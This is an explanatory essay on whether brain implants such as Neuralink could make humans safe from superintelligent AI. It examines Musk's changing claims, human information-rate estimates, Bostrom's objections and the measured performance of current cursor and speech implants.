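# Whether merging humans with machines is a route to AI safety, and whether superintelligence needs Neuralink

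## What Musk said, and what merging with AI means

Merging with AI would mean connecting a person to an artificial intelligence so closely that the two think or act as one system. Supporters see it as a way for people to keep some power and purpose once machines become far more intelligent than humans. The usual proposal relies on a brain-computer interface, a device that records brain activity for a computer to use, stimulates the brain, or does both. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop such devices. For most of the company's history, he has described it as partly a response to the dangers of AI.

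In June 2025 Musk said that Neuralink is not necessary for digital superintelligence. He uses that term for AI that is smarter than any human at anything, according to Podex's digest of the talk, *Digital Superintelligence, Multiplanetary Life, and How to Be Useful ft. Elon Musk*. He was speaking at AI Startup School, a free conference that the start-up investor Y Combinator held in San Francisco. In *Join us at AI Startup School*, Y Combinator announced an audience of 2,000 students and recent graduates. Musk spoke to them remotely, as Benzinga reported in *Elon Musk Shares Best Advice With AI Engineers, Do This…* (2025).

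The interviewer said Neuralink was trying to narrow the gap between what people and machines can send each other. He asked Musk how critical this was for superintelligence, and whether the link would eventually write to the brain as well as read from it. Roger's Note's *Elon Musk:數位超級智慧、多行星生命、如何發揮作用*, a Chinese translation of the whole talk, contains Musk's full answer. Musk said superintelligence does not require Neuralink and will happen before Neuralink reaches scale. But he said implants can widen the channel between people and computers, above all for the information people send out, and will eventually go beyond repairing injuries and greatly increase intelligence and the range of the senses. Superintelligence will come long before that, he added, but Neuralink may at least help people appreciate the AI better. Summify's *Elon Musk*, an English summary of the same talk, also has him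 saying that Neuralink is inessential and that superintelligence will come first.

Musk had earlier promised people a share in the intelligence itself. Appreciating an AI is a more modest benefit, because a person can understand the AI better without being part of it.

### How Musk's position moved

Musk was worried about superintelligence before Neuralink existed. On 3 August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and is not needed after that. Ginevra Davis's *The Silicon Man*, in Arena Magazine, opens with this remark.

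Two years later he described a remedy to Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator and now head of the AI company OpenAI. In the interview, which Altman (2016) published as *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, Musk argued that phones and computers already make people superhuman, but that a slow connection to those devices holds them back. Muskwiki's *Neuralink*, an online compilation of his interviews, also records his proposal for a better link between the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and a person's "digital extension", so that people would merge with AI and collectively be the AI.

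By April 2017 a company, Neuralink, was pursuing this remedy. Fortune (2017) reported Musk's view that humans would need implants, or "neural laces", to keep up with godlike computers. He hoped to sell the first product, a treatment for severe brain injuries, within about four years. In 2018 he told "Axios on HBO" that Neuralink's long-term aspiration was "to achieve a symbiosis with artificial intelligence". Axios, in *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, also reported that he wanted a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not hold a monopoly on it in purely digital form. He thought this was "probably on the order of a decade" away.

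In 2019 Musk said on the podcast of Lex Fridman, a researcher at MIT, that events become "extremely unstable" once digital superintelligence exists. To minimise the risk to humanity, he said, Neuralink had to connect brains to machines before that point or soon after it (Brown, *Elon Musk says Neuralink could bring A.I. 'superintelligence' to the brain*). In the same interview he also asked for a government agency to oversee AI, like the American regulators for aviation and food. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, was among the researchers who rejected the whole plan. He had called it "nonsense" a few months earlier and wanted attention to go to autonomous weapons and unjust automated decisions.

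Another reason Musk has given for merging is the worry that people would stop mattering even if AI were not hostile. Fortune (2022) quoted him as saying that "even in a benign A.I. scenario, we will be left behind", but that with a brain interface "we can actually go along for the ride".

Musk still held this long-term aim in the summer of 2024, half a year after Neuralink's first human implant. In a company presentation that July, he said that closer symbiosis would reduce the risk from AI but would take many years (transcript in Metacast's *Elon Musk Neuralink Update*, 2024). He repeated the goal to Fridman in August, as Ma (2024) noted in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*. Muskwiki's paraphrase of that interview has him saying that the idea might help with AI safety but was no panacea.

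Musk's June 2025 answer changed his schedule more than his aim. He still wanted implants to speed up communication and enlarge human abilities. In 2019 he had treated superintelligence as a deadline for the interface, but by 2025 he expected to miss that deadline by a long way. He did not explain in his answer what this would mean for human safety. Elsewhere in the talk he named strict adherence to truth, which does not require an implant, as the most important thing for making AI safe.

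Musk's later remarks are less hopeful that humans can keep up with AI. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that he doubted humans would still be in control in ten years, and he compared the coming gap in intelligence to the one between humans and chimpanzees, according to SmokingJoe's forum post summarising the interview, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He had once hoped that humanity would not be the boot loader for machine intelligence. In October he said that this could be a success, provided that superintelligence spreads beyond Earth, though he still warned about AI's dangers, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026).

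He has not settled on that view either. In early December 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为"黑猩猩部落"* (2026), an account of his appearance on a *Tablet* magazine podcast. In it, Musk declined to reduce humans to a boot loader and called them civilisation's most reliable safety net. He reasoned that nobody has yet shown digital superintelligence to be dependable, while humans have a long record of surviving on Earth. That is an argument for keeping people as a backup, and it would hold equally well if nobody ever had an implant.

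### Interfaces, merging and alignment

Engineers say a device "reads" when it records signals from the brain and "writes" when it sends signals in. The implant in Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, reads. An accident in 2016 paralysed him from the neck down. On 28 January 2024, a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circle of his skull so that a robot could sew fine threads into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Electrodes on the threads record the electrical activity of nearby neurons, and the implant sends the signals wirelessly to a computer, which lets him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. The implant for blind people that Musk described at AI Startup School would write, because it would send images directly into the visual cortex.

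*The Merge*, Vance's cover story for *LIFE* magazine, presents Arbaugh's operation as the beginning of what Silicon Valley calls "the Merge", the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. That fairly describes where some people want the technology to go, but it is too strong for Arbaugh's implant, which gives him an interface to a computer without merging him with an AI. He can use the cursor to play chess, send texts or type a question to a chatbot, but the chatbot remains a separate system, as it is for anyone using a mouse.

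Some people also use "merge" for arrangements that need no interface. Altman wrote in 2017 that a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He counted close friendship with a chatbot as one form of merging. Many people in the technology industry support the general idea, according to a 2026 *Politico* article that caltrek excerpted in *BCIs & Neurotechnology News and Discussions*. The article's example was D. Scott Phoenix, who told the TED conference that year that people would resist integration for a while, as they did with smartphones, and then give in: "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with." Altman's broad usage makes merging easy to achieve, but it removes most of the supposed protection, because a person and a chatbot who are friends may still have different goals. The safety argument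 needs the narrower sense, in which person and AI work as a single system.

Merging also differs from alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. A higher-bandwidth connection between a brain and an AI does not by itself change the AI's goals, so anyone who expects merging to produce shared goals has to explain how it would do so.

### Three ways an interface might help

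The philosopher Robert Long has sorted the possible uses of brain-computer interfaces for AI safety into enhancement, merging and aid to alignment.

Enhancement raises a person's own abilities. In June 2025, Musk gave the example of an implant that might one day let people see infrared, ultraviolet or radar. Experimenters have already used a neural implant to let rats detect infrared light. More intelligent people might supervise AI systems better or make faster progress on alignment, but they would remain separate from those systems.

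Merging would end that separation. In the 2019 interview, Musk described two existing layers of the brain, a limbic system that drives impulses and a cortex that reasons and tries to keep them in check. He proposed a third layer of digital superintelligence, much more intelligent than the cortex, that would coexist peacefully with the other two. He had told Axios that phones and computers already form a crude version of this layer, so on his account the implant would improve a connection people have had for years.

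Used as an aid to alignment, the interface supplies training data. Developers already train AI systems on human judgements, often by asking people which of two answers is better. A brain recording could add much more detail to each judgement, such as whether the person found an answer funny, disgusting or doubtful. Developers might also train a model to imitate both a person's brain activity and their writing, in the hope that it would reason more like a human. Researchers would first have to establish which signals go with which reactions, perhaps by recording people's brain responses to things that reliably amuse or disgust them. It is an open question whether training on brain data would work any better than asking people to rate answers on a finer scale, which costs far less.

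These uses need different hardware, and Musk's prediction about timing matters more for some than for others. Enhancement and merging require writing to the brain as well as reading from it, and probably breakthroughs in surgery and implant materials. Merging also needs wide adoption if it is to spread intelligence beyond governments and corporations, as Musk wanted in 2018. It won't do that if superintelligence arrives while only a few thousand people have implants. Collecting brain data for alignment requires only reading, possibly with sensors outside the skull, and a developer might get enough from a modest group of volunteers. This use would hardly suffer if Neuralink failed to reach scale in time, as long as the recordings exist while people are still training the AI.

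### What "not necessary" can mean

The claim that Neuralink is unnecessary is unclear unless it specifies what Neuralink is unnecessary for. In debates about merging, it can mean that engineers can build digital superintelligence without brain implants, that superintelligence will arrive before implants are in wide use, or that people can survive the arrival of superintelligence, and do well afterwards, without implants.

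Musk's answer in June 2025 covered construction and timing. The construction claim is hard to dispute, since AI companies have built all their leading systems so far without connecting them to anyone's brain. The timing claim is a forecast that depends on how quickly AI and brain implants progress. The safety claim does not follow from these two. Suppose a company completes a superintelligence in 2030, people without implants lose control of it in 2032, and brain implants would not have come into wide use until 2045. Engineers needed no implants to build the system, and it arrived first, but the people without implants were not safe. This scenario may be unlikely, but it contains no contradiction.

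So a defender of merging can accept everything Musk said about Neuralink and superintelligence in June 2025 and still believe that people can't be safe without implants. Musk's own position in 2019 was similar. He thought humanity needed Neuralink soon because AI developers could proceed without it. Someone who holds that view would take the news that superintelligence will arrive before the implants as a reason to slow AI down or speed implants up.

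The timing claim still creates a problem for this defender. If superintelligence arrives years before implants are common, something else has to keep people safe in the meantime, and whatever works for ten years might keep working. The defender then needs a reason to expect that protection to fail. Musk's remark about being left behind in a benign scenario suggests one. People without implants might survive the arrival of superintelligence but gradually lose influence as decisions pass to systems they cannot understand. In that case, merging could still matter if it came late, but it would not protect anyone from the most sudden dangers.

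A more cautious defender can accept all three claims and say only that merging would improve the odds, which is close to what Musk told Fridman in 2024. This position is easier to defend, but it makes the case for merging less urgent. Brain implants then have to compete with every other way of reducing the risk from AI, on cost and speed as well as effect. Both kinds of defender still have to explain how a link to the brain would make anyone safer, and Musk's explanation starts with how fast people can communicate.

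## The argument that humans communicate too slowly

Musk gave the fullest version of this argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024 (*Transcript for Elon Musk*). He said that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a whole day. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An AI might communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second. Musk said that even a benign AI would get bored waiting for people to produce a few words, and that for the AI it would be "like talking to a tree".

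Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People send out information very slowly.
2. AI systems will exchange information vastly faster.
3. An AI that has to wait so long for each human message will stop dealing with people, even if it means them no harm.
4. A brain interface can make human communication thousands of times faster or more.
5. Therefore a brain interface would keep people involved in what AI does.

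Computers exchange data faster than people talk, but the prediction that an AI would lose interest in slow partners is a guess about its motives, which may have little to do with bandwidth. Chatbots, for example, already wait as long as a user takes to reply.

Most of the published dispute is about whether an interface could speed people up so much. Musk assumes that people have far more to communicate than they can speak or type. He told Fridman that a speaker has to model the listener's state of mind, compress a concept into a few syllables and hope that the listener unpacks it into something similar. He thinks much of the brain's work goes into this compression, which loses detail. But he conceded that compression may be useful, because it forces people to work out what matters most. He said that people with a faster link would probably become more verbose, just as programs filled up with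 "fluff" once computers had plenty of memory.

### Checking Musk's sum

Musk reached his figure by pointing out that a day has 86,400 seconds and that nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in a day. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models process, typically a word or part of one. His conclusion follows only if a token carries one bit, and most carry more. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the Caltech researchers Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that English text carries about one bit per character, or five bits for a five-letter word. At that rate, a person needs only 17,280 words to average one bit per second over 24 hours. Someone speaking at 160 words a minute, a comfortable pace for a narrator, would say that many in 108 minutes. Zheng and Meister also list a higher estimate for speech, 39 bits per second across 17 languages, which would reduce the time needed to 37 minutes.

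Musk's "less than one" bit per second is too low for talkative people, but it is still the right order of magnitude. On the lower estimate, a person who talks for half an hour a day averages about 0.3 bits per second over a full day, and one who talks for five hours averages 2.8. The higher estimate roughly triples both figures. A typist working at 120 words a minute for eight hours without a break would average 3.3.

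A daily average is the wrong figure to compare with the speed of a data link, because it includes hours when people are asleep or have nothing to say, and a faster connection would not fill those hours. While talking, people convey between 13 and 39 bits per second.

Musk's terabits also include every bit that passes through a data link, however predictable, whereas the figures for speech leave the predictable part out. High-definition video takes about five million bits per second (The New York Times, 2024), but a viewer takes in only a tiny part of that. Counted in the same way as human speech, a chatbot that wrote a hundred words a second would send about 500 bits per second. AI systems can also run as many copies at once and exchange data other than text, so they would still communicate far faster than people, but the gap in meaningful information is much harder to estimate than Musk's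 comparison suggests.

His remedy would not close the gap he describes either. He told Fridman that implants might reach a megabit, or a million bits, per second in about five years, but an AI communicating at a terabit per second would still be a million times faster. A message that took the AI one second to send would take the implant user eleven and a half days, compared with more than 3,000 years at ten bits per second. If an AI would get bored with slower partners, it would probably still get bored with implant users. A better argument, which doesn't depend on the comparison with AI, is that a person with a megabit link could tell a machine far more about what they know and want, though this works only if people have a megabit of information to convey every second.

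### How researchers measure an information rate

The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how to measure such rates in 1948. In his theory, sending information means removing uncertainty. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* gives his formula for the rate:

R = [U(X) − U(X|Y)] / t

Here U(X) is the uncertainty about an input X, U(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once someone knows the output Y, and t is the time in seconds. The uncertainty is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible inputs, where p is the probability of each input. For eight equally likely inputs, this is three bits. Suppose one of eight lamps lights up at random and a person presses the matching key. If they do this twice a second without mistakes, their rate is six bits per second. Mistakes lower the rate because they leave some uncertainty about which lamp was lit.

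Zheng and Meister apply this method to ordinary behaviour. A typist who produces 120 words a minute makes ten keystrokes a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 4.7 bits and the typist's rate would be 47 bits per second. But a reader of English can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit and the typist's rate is ten bits per second. Expert typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to type random characters. Hitting a key harder than usual does not raise the rate, because it does not change the text.

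The same method gives similar results for quite different activities:

| Activity | What Zheng and Meister counted | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 keystrokes a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute, 5 bits each | 13 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | One of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | One of about 2²²⁶ orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
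| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |

Professional players of the video game StarCraft also reach about ten bits per second, and top Tetris players about seven. The rates for reading (28 to 45) and recognising objects (30 to 50) are higher. "Ten bits per second" is therefore a round number for a range of roughly five to fifty. Pointing with a mouse is at the low end, with volunteers in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* averaging between 4.8 and 6.4 bits per second.

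The cube and the cards suggest that slow muscles are not the main obstacle. When Tommy Cherry set a record for solving a cube blindfolded, he spent 5.5 seconds looking at it and about 7.5 seconds turning it. If his hands had been the main obstacle, looking would have taken a much smaller share of the time. Memorising cards requires hardly any movement, yet it isn't much faster than typing.

The senses take in far more than this. One cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in an eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister estimate that only about one in every hundred million bits the senses collect affects what a person does. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about ten bits per second, as much as the whole person. They admit that they cannot explain why the rate for the whole person is so low.

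### The "Musk illusion"

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through Neuralink at about ten bits per second, however many electrodes were used, and say he could use a telephone instead. They think people feel that their inner life is much richer than anything they can express because they could do or think any of about a thousand things in the next second, even though they will do only one. Zheng and Meister call this mistake "the Musk illusion".

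They apply the same reasoning to medical implants. They suggest that, without surgery, a camera could describe a scene aloud to a blind person and most paralysed people could operate a robotic limb with a few spoken commands.

If they are right, the slow part of communication is deciding what to say, and an implant that reads the decision will not make people decide faster. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could get past the limit. People seem to pursue only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, though considering them all at once would be a huge advantage. Meister told the magazine that almost nothing is known about why people think this way, so researchers cannot rule out that some future device would get around the limit.

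### Objections to the ten-bit figure

Some critics think Zheng and Meister left out most of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics, a brain-implant company, estimated how much information it takes to describe a person's posture. He assumed 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, sampled ten times a second. Even this crude description takes about 465 bits per second.

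This objection does not help Musk's argument much. A continuous record of someone's ankle and hip positions would give an AI more information about how that person was standing, but hardly any more about what they wanted. Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks and calls the case for it "pretty airtight". Even Angle, who has a commercial interest in high-bandwidth implants, concedes that the findings undermine stories in which a brain interface frees the mind from a slow body. He writes that if human behaviour amounts to less than 100 bits per second, a telephone modem from 1959 could transmit everything a person wants to do.

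Angle's other objections are better, though they support a different use for implants. Reading a slow signal may take a lot of data. A police camera needs a detailed image to read a number plate, even though the plate is only a few characters long. Similarly, an implant may need thousands of electrodes to work out a decision that carries a few bits. Adding electrodes may therefore reduce the implant's errors without increasing how much the person has to say.

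He also argues that experience has value beyond its effect on decisions. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into one hoop when a screen shows a cat and into another when it shows a dog. The decision carries one bit. A paralysed player could send that bit to a computer that makes the throw, but would miss the fun of the game. This is a good reason to restore people's sight and movement as fully as possible, but it doesn't show that they could tell an AI more than they do now.

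Psychologists have also worried for decades about using information theory to measure thought. *Information Theory and Cognition* cites Shannon's own warning against borrowing from it carelessly. His theory deals with whole sets of possible messages, whereas people care about the particular message they receive, and the bit count does not measure how important that message is. An order to shut down a dangerous system may carry only one bit, and a telegraph could deliver it in time. Bandwidth is therefore a poor guide to how much control a person has, although delay can matter when a machine acts quickly. Musk made a related point when he told Fridman that memes are a kind of data compression. A meme conveys a lot in very little because the audience already knows the idea behind it. This suggests that people could also communicate more with an AI by giving it more shared background.

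*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) offers the most useful reply for a defender of Musk. Jiang, a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, points out that the measurements all come from people using their natural bodies. A faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist without showing up in them, and how fast it runs is still unknown. Jiang doubts that it is faster by orders of magnitude. Mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume as they evolved, but the timing of brain rhythms hardly changed, perhaps because brains have to keep pace with muscles. This evidence is indirect and mostly concerns movement, so Musk could still be right.

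Jiang also separates three things that people call bandwidth: how much neural activity an interface can record, how many brain states software can tell apart, and how much information a person can use or express. Recording more need not let a person express equally more. An implant might detect a word that someone considered and then rejected, or an emotion they would rather keep private. The person has to choose and confirm such a signal before it counts as something they said, and that takes time. Software can save some of this time by predicting the next word, as a phone keyboard does. Jiang therefore expects large gains at first, especially for people who can no longer move or speak as they intend, and smaller gains later.

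### Bostrom's objections

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case against brain interfaces ten years before Zheng and Meister. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he judged them an unlikely path to greater-than-human intelligence. His objections mostly concern getting information into the brain and passing thoughts between brains, which the figures for speech and typing do not measure.

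Bostrom pointed out that healthy people's eyes already give them a fast input channel, and that a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting what they see. Observations from the 1950s support him. About a megabyte of visual information leaves the retina every second, according to *Vision (2025)*, which is enough to encode a book. People recognise only about 40 bits of it, enough for a short sentence. The brain therefore discards nearly everything the eye sends, and it would also discard most of the extra information from a cable that delivered ten times as much.

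Bostrom argues that the slow step is understanding information. A student can look at a page of mathematics in a second and need a week to understand it. Sending the page straight to the visual cortex would save at most that second. To learn faster, the student would need a brain that is better at understanding, which a faster connection would not provide. This matters for safety because a person supervising an AI has to understand what it is doing to make useful decisions.

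He also argued that brains share no common code for thoughts. Computers can exchange files because their designers agreed on formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing ideas as it learns. A pattern of activity that stands for "justice" in one person's brain would probably mean nothing in another's. Jiang makes a similar point about skills. A pattern copied from one pianist's cortex to another's would have to fit the second pianist's hands, muscles and years of practice.

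An experiment in 2014 shows how people get around this problem. *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* describes how a volunteer in Thiruvananthapuram, India, sent the word "hola" to another in Strasbourg, France. The researchers turned each letter into five bits, which made 20 for the word, and sent the word seven times to guard against errors. The sender's brain activity supplied the 140 bits, a computer emailed them, and magnetic pulses delivered them to the receiver's brain. The link carried only the word's spelling, so it relied on a cipher the researchers had agreed on, and "hola" meant something only to people who knew the word.

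Software weakens this objection, at least for reading the brain. A program can learn one person's patterns and translate them, so the two brains don't need to share a code. Jiang notes that recent systems can reconstruct some of the meaning of language that people hear or imagine. Putting an idea into someone's brain is harder, because the program would need a model of how that particular brain represents the idea, and the person would still have to understand it.

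### Whether the brain could learn to use a new channel

The best reply to Bostrom is that the brain could do the translating itself. Babies learn through practice to interpret signals from their eyes and ears. Someone who lived with an implant for years might learn to use its signals in the same way. The rats that detected infrared light through an implant are an early example.

Bostrom anticipated this reply. He argued that if a brain can learn to find patterns in a new stream of signals, it could use the same ability on information presented through the eyes or ears, without surgery. Infrared goggles, for instance, let a person see warm objects in the dark. His answer is convincing for most information that a healthy person might want to take in.

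It is weaker in two cases. The first is output, because the eyes can't send information to a computer nearly as fast as they receive it. People have only slow output channels to practise with, so experiments with keyboards and voices can't show what a brain could learn to do with a faster one. The second is stimulation that changes learning itself. Jiang thinks implants might guide the brain's rewiring and help people learn skills faster, though they would still have to practise with their own bodies. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could ever write facts or abstract ideas into the brain. If stimulation did help people understand things faster, it would speed up the step that Bostrom identified as slow, but the benefit would come from better learning and might need very little bandwidth.

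Zheng and Meister note that a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can make simple decisions much as monkeys do, and that hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. The brain apparently has enough neurons to do many things at once, so the limit may come from how it organises them. Training with a new channel might change that organisation, but evolution may have fixed it too firmly.

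An experiment could decide between these possibilities. Researchers would give people an implant, let them train with it for years, and then test them on tasks with right and wrong answers. They would have to subtract whatever the software had guessed for the user, since good prediction can make a slow person look fast. If someone still sustained several hundred bits per second after that correction, it would show that the ten-bit limit comes from hands and mouths and that Musk was right about the bottleneck.

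## What brain interfaces can do, and whether they could arrive in time

Nobody has run that experiment. But a few dozen people with paralysis have brain implants, and some use them for most of the day, so researchers have measured what the devices can do.

### From an intention to a cursor

Noland Arbaugh's injury stopped his brain's commands from reaching his muscles, but his motor cortex still becomes active when he tries to move his hand. Some neurons there fire faster when he tries to move it left, others when he tries to move it right or up. Neuralink's implant picks up this activity with 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026). The Utah array, a block of stiff silicon needles that academic groups have used for much of their best work, has up to 96 electrodes.

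In the voltage that each electrode records, the firing of a nearby neuron appears as a brief spike. On Arbaugh's computer, a program called a decoder turns these signals into movement. The simplest decoders use a weighted sum:

v = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here v is the cursor's horizontal speed, x₁ to xₙ are the amounts of activity on each electrode over the last fraction of a second, w₁ to wₙ are weights, and b is a constant. A second sum gives the vertical speed. To find the weights, the software records activity while the user tries to follow targets on the screen, then matches it with the movements the user must have intended, given where the targets were. After that, Arbaugh watches the cursor and corrects its course, as anyone with a mouse does. He relies on sight for feedback because the implant sends no signals into his brain.

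Engineers measure cursor control with a game in which the player clicks whichever square of a grid lights up. On a grid of 1,024 squares, a correct click is worth about ten bits, and a wrong click cancels a correct one. A score of eight bits per second means a correct click about every 1.25 seconds.

Arbaugh scored 4.6 bits per second in his first session, already a record for a brain interface, and later reached 8.0. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that its own engineers scored about ten with a mouse. In the weeks after Arbaugh's surgery, some of the threads slipped out of his brain and his score fell to about two. Without operating again, Neuralink changed the software to rely more on the combined activity of groups of neurons, and his score rose past its earlier level.

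Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reported that 21 people had joined Neuralink's trials by January 2026. Several had exceeded the eight to ten bits per second that the company gives for able-bodied mouse users, and one, Nick, did so in his first week. Others typed 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements on a keyboard.

### From attempted speech to words

Speech implants work in much the same way but record from the part of the motor cortex that controls the lips, tongue and voice box. In 2023 David Brandman, a neurosurgeon at UC Davis, implanted four arrays with a total of 256 electrodes in that area of Casey Harrell's brain. Harrell has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, and his speech is very hard to understand.

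*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound Harrell is trying to make. A language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read them aloud. The equipment connects to the arrays by wires through his skin. A carer sets it up in about 20 minutes, and Harrell can then use it alone for up to 19 hours. In less than two years he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours, produced almost two million words and kept a full-time job.

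UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) reports over 99% accuracy in tests where Harrell used his voice to read sentences from a screen, at about 31 words a minute. Mouthing the words silently tires him less and was faster, but with more errors. In daily life, 53% of his sentences came out exactly right the first time. He corrected another 13% and rated 26% as mostly correct.

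Two other participants in BrainGate, the research programme that includes Harrell's trial, have typed by attempting finger movements. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 22 words a minute. The table converts these speeds at Zheng and Meister's rate of five bits a word, with no deduction for errors.

| Task | User | Speed | Bits per second | Errors |
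|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Arbaugh, 2024 | – | 8.0 | Included in the score |
| Cursor | Harrell | – | 2.9 | Included in the score |
| Typing | Faster of two BrainGate users | 22 words a minute | 1.8 | 1.6% of words |
| Speech, reading aloud | Harrell | 31 words a minute | 2.6 | Under 1% of words |
| Speech, reading silently | Harrell | 50 words a minute | 4.1 | 3.5% of words |
| Speech, daily use | Harrell | 56 words a minute | 4.7 | 47% of sentences not exactly right at first |

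Some earlier speech systems were faster, but they made more mistakes or allowed fewer words. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes a woman with electrodes on the surface of her brain who reached a median of 78 words a minute, with a quarter of the words wrong. With a later decoder, the same woman managed 91 words a minute when limited to 50 phrases and 47.5 with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, according to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026).

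Neuralink has its own speech trial, VOICE. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that the implant has turned a patient's imagined speech into sound, in the voice the patient had before falling ill. The company is aiming for 140 words a minute, the pace of ordinary conversation, or about 12 bits per second.

### Writing to the brain

All these implants only read signals from the brain. For decades, doctors have also used devices that send signals into the nervous system, but those signals are simple. Deep brain stimulators calm the tremor of Parkinson's disease with repeated pulses, and cochlear implants let deaf people hear by stimulating the hearing nerve through at most about twenty electrodes.

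Sight needs far more detail. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández's team in Spain reported that a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex could see points of light and use them to recognise some letters. Neuralink's vision implant, Blindsight, would use the same principle. Musk said in January 2026 that the company was ready to test it in people once regulators agreed, and compared the first images to early Atari graphics. In September, Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page still listed the trial as "upcoming".

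So far, implants have only restored abilities that people had lost or provided substitutes for them, though Musk hopes that Blindsight will one day surpass natural sight. Nick's cursor speed comes closest to an exception, since he may point faster than most people can with a mouse. But a healthy person talking to a computer conveys more information per second than he does by pointing. The best evidence that an implant can add a new sense still comes from the rats that detected infrared light.

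### How far away a megabit is

In August 2024, Musk told Fridman that implants might reach a megabit per second in about five years. At the time, the best cursor score was close to Arbaugh's eight bits per second. By January 2026 it was a little over ten, about 100,000 times slower than a megabit per second. To reach that speed by August 2029, the rate would now have to double roughly every two months.

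Musk might have meant the data an implant collects, and by that measure he has been right for years. Software that samples 1,024 electrodes 20,000 times a second, at ten bits a sample, takes in about 200 million bits per second. Nearly all of this is noise or unrelated to what the user wants to do. Angle's company, Paradromics, advertises a more demanding benchmark on its *Clinical Study* page, of over 200 bits per second with a 56-millisecond delay. Paradromics measured this before its human trials, so it describes how much the hardware can pick up from a brain, not how much a person can express with it.

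Adding electrodes will help, but with diminishing returns. According to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, decoding improves with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 brings about the same gain as going from 100 to 1,000. Progress in recording has also been slow. The neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording estimated that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles about every 7.4 years. At that pace, going from a thousand neurons to a million would take about 74 years. Neuralink and its rivals have far more money than the academic laboratories behind that trend and may well beat it, but meeting Musk's date would require beating it by a huge margin.

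Even a perfect device might not let people communicate much faster, if Zheng and Meister are right that people have only about ten bits per second to send. The results so far can't settle whether that limit is real, because current implants are no faster than it.

### Merge Labs and the ultrasound route

Electrodes detect only nearby neurons and destroy others on the way in. Meister has proposed measuring this damage with a "butcher number", the number of neurons a probe kills for each one it records. It is about 200 for a Utah array and 2.5 for Neuropixels, a much finer probe. An interface to the whole brain would need a butcher number near zero, which electrodes may never achieve.

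A new company, Merge Labs, wants to replace electrodes with ultrasound and specially designed proteins. Its founders include Altman, who had called a merge humanity's best hope, and Alex Blania, who runs the identity-checking project World. Its scientists include Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech professor, and the neurotechnology researchers Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. In January 2026 it announced $252 million in funding from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video-game billionaire Gabe Newell and others. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* quotes Blania saying that the founders consulted every kind of scientist and concluded that "nothing right now is actually on the path" to what they wanted.

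Ultrasound passes through centimetres of brain tissue, whereas Neuralink's threads reach a few millimetres. Existing systems use it to detect blood flow, because nearby vessels bring more blood to active neurons, which changes the echoes. Zhang (2026), who reviewed the technique, writes that it can distinguish points about a tenth of a millimetre apart, a space that holds dozens of neurons. It takes two to five pictures a second.

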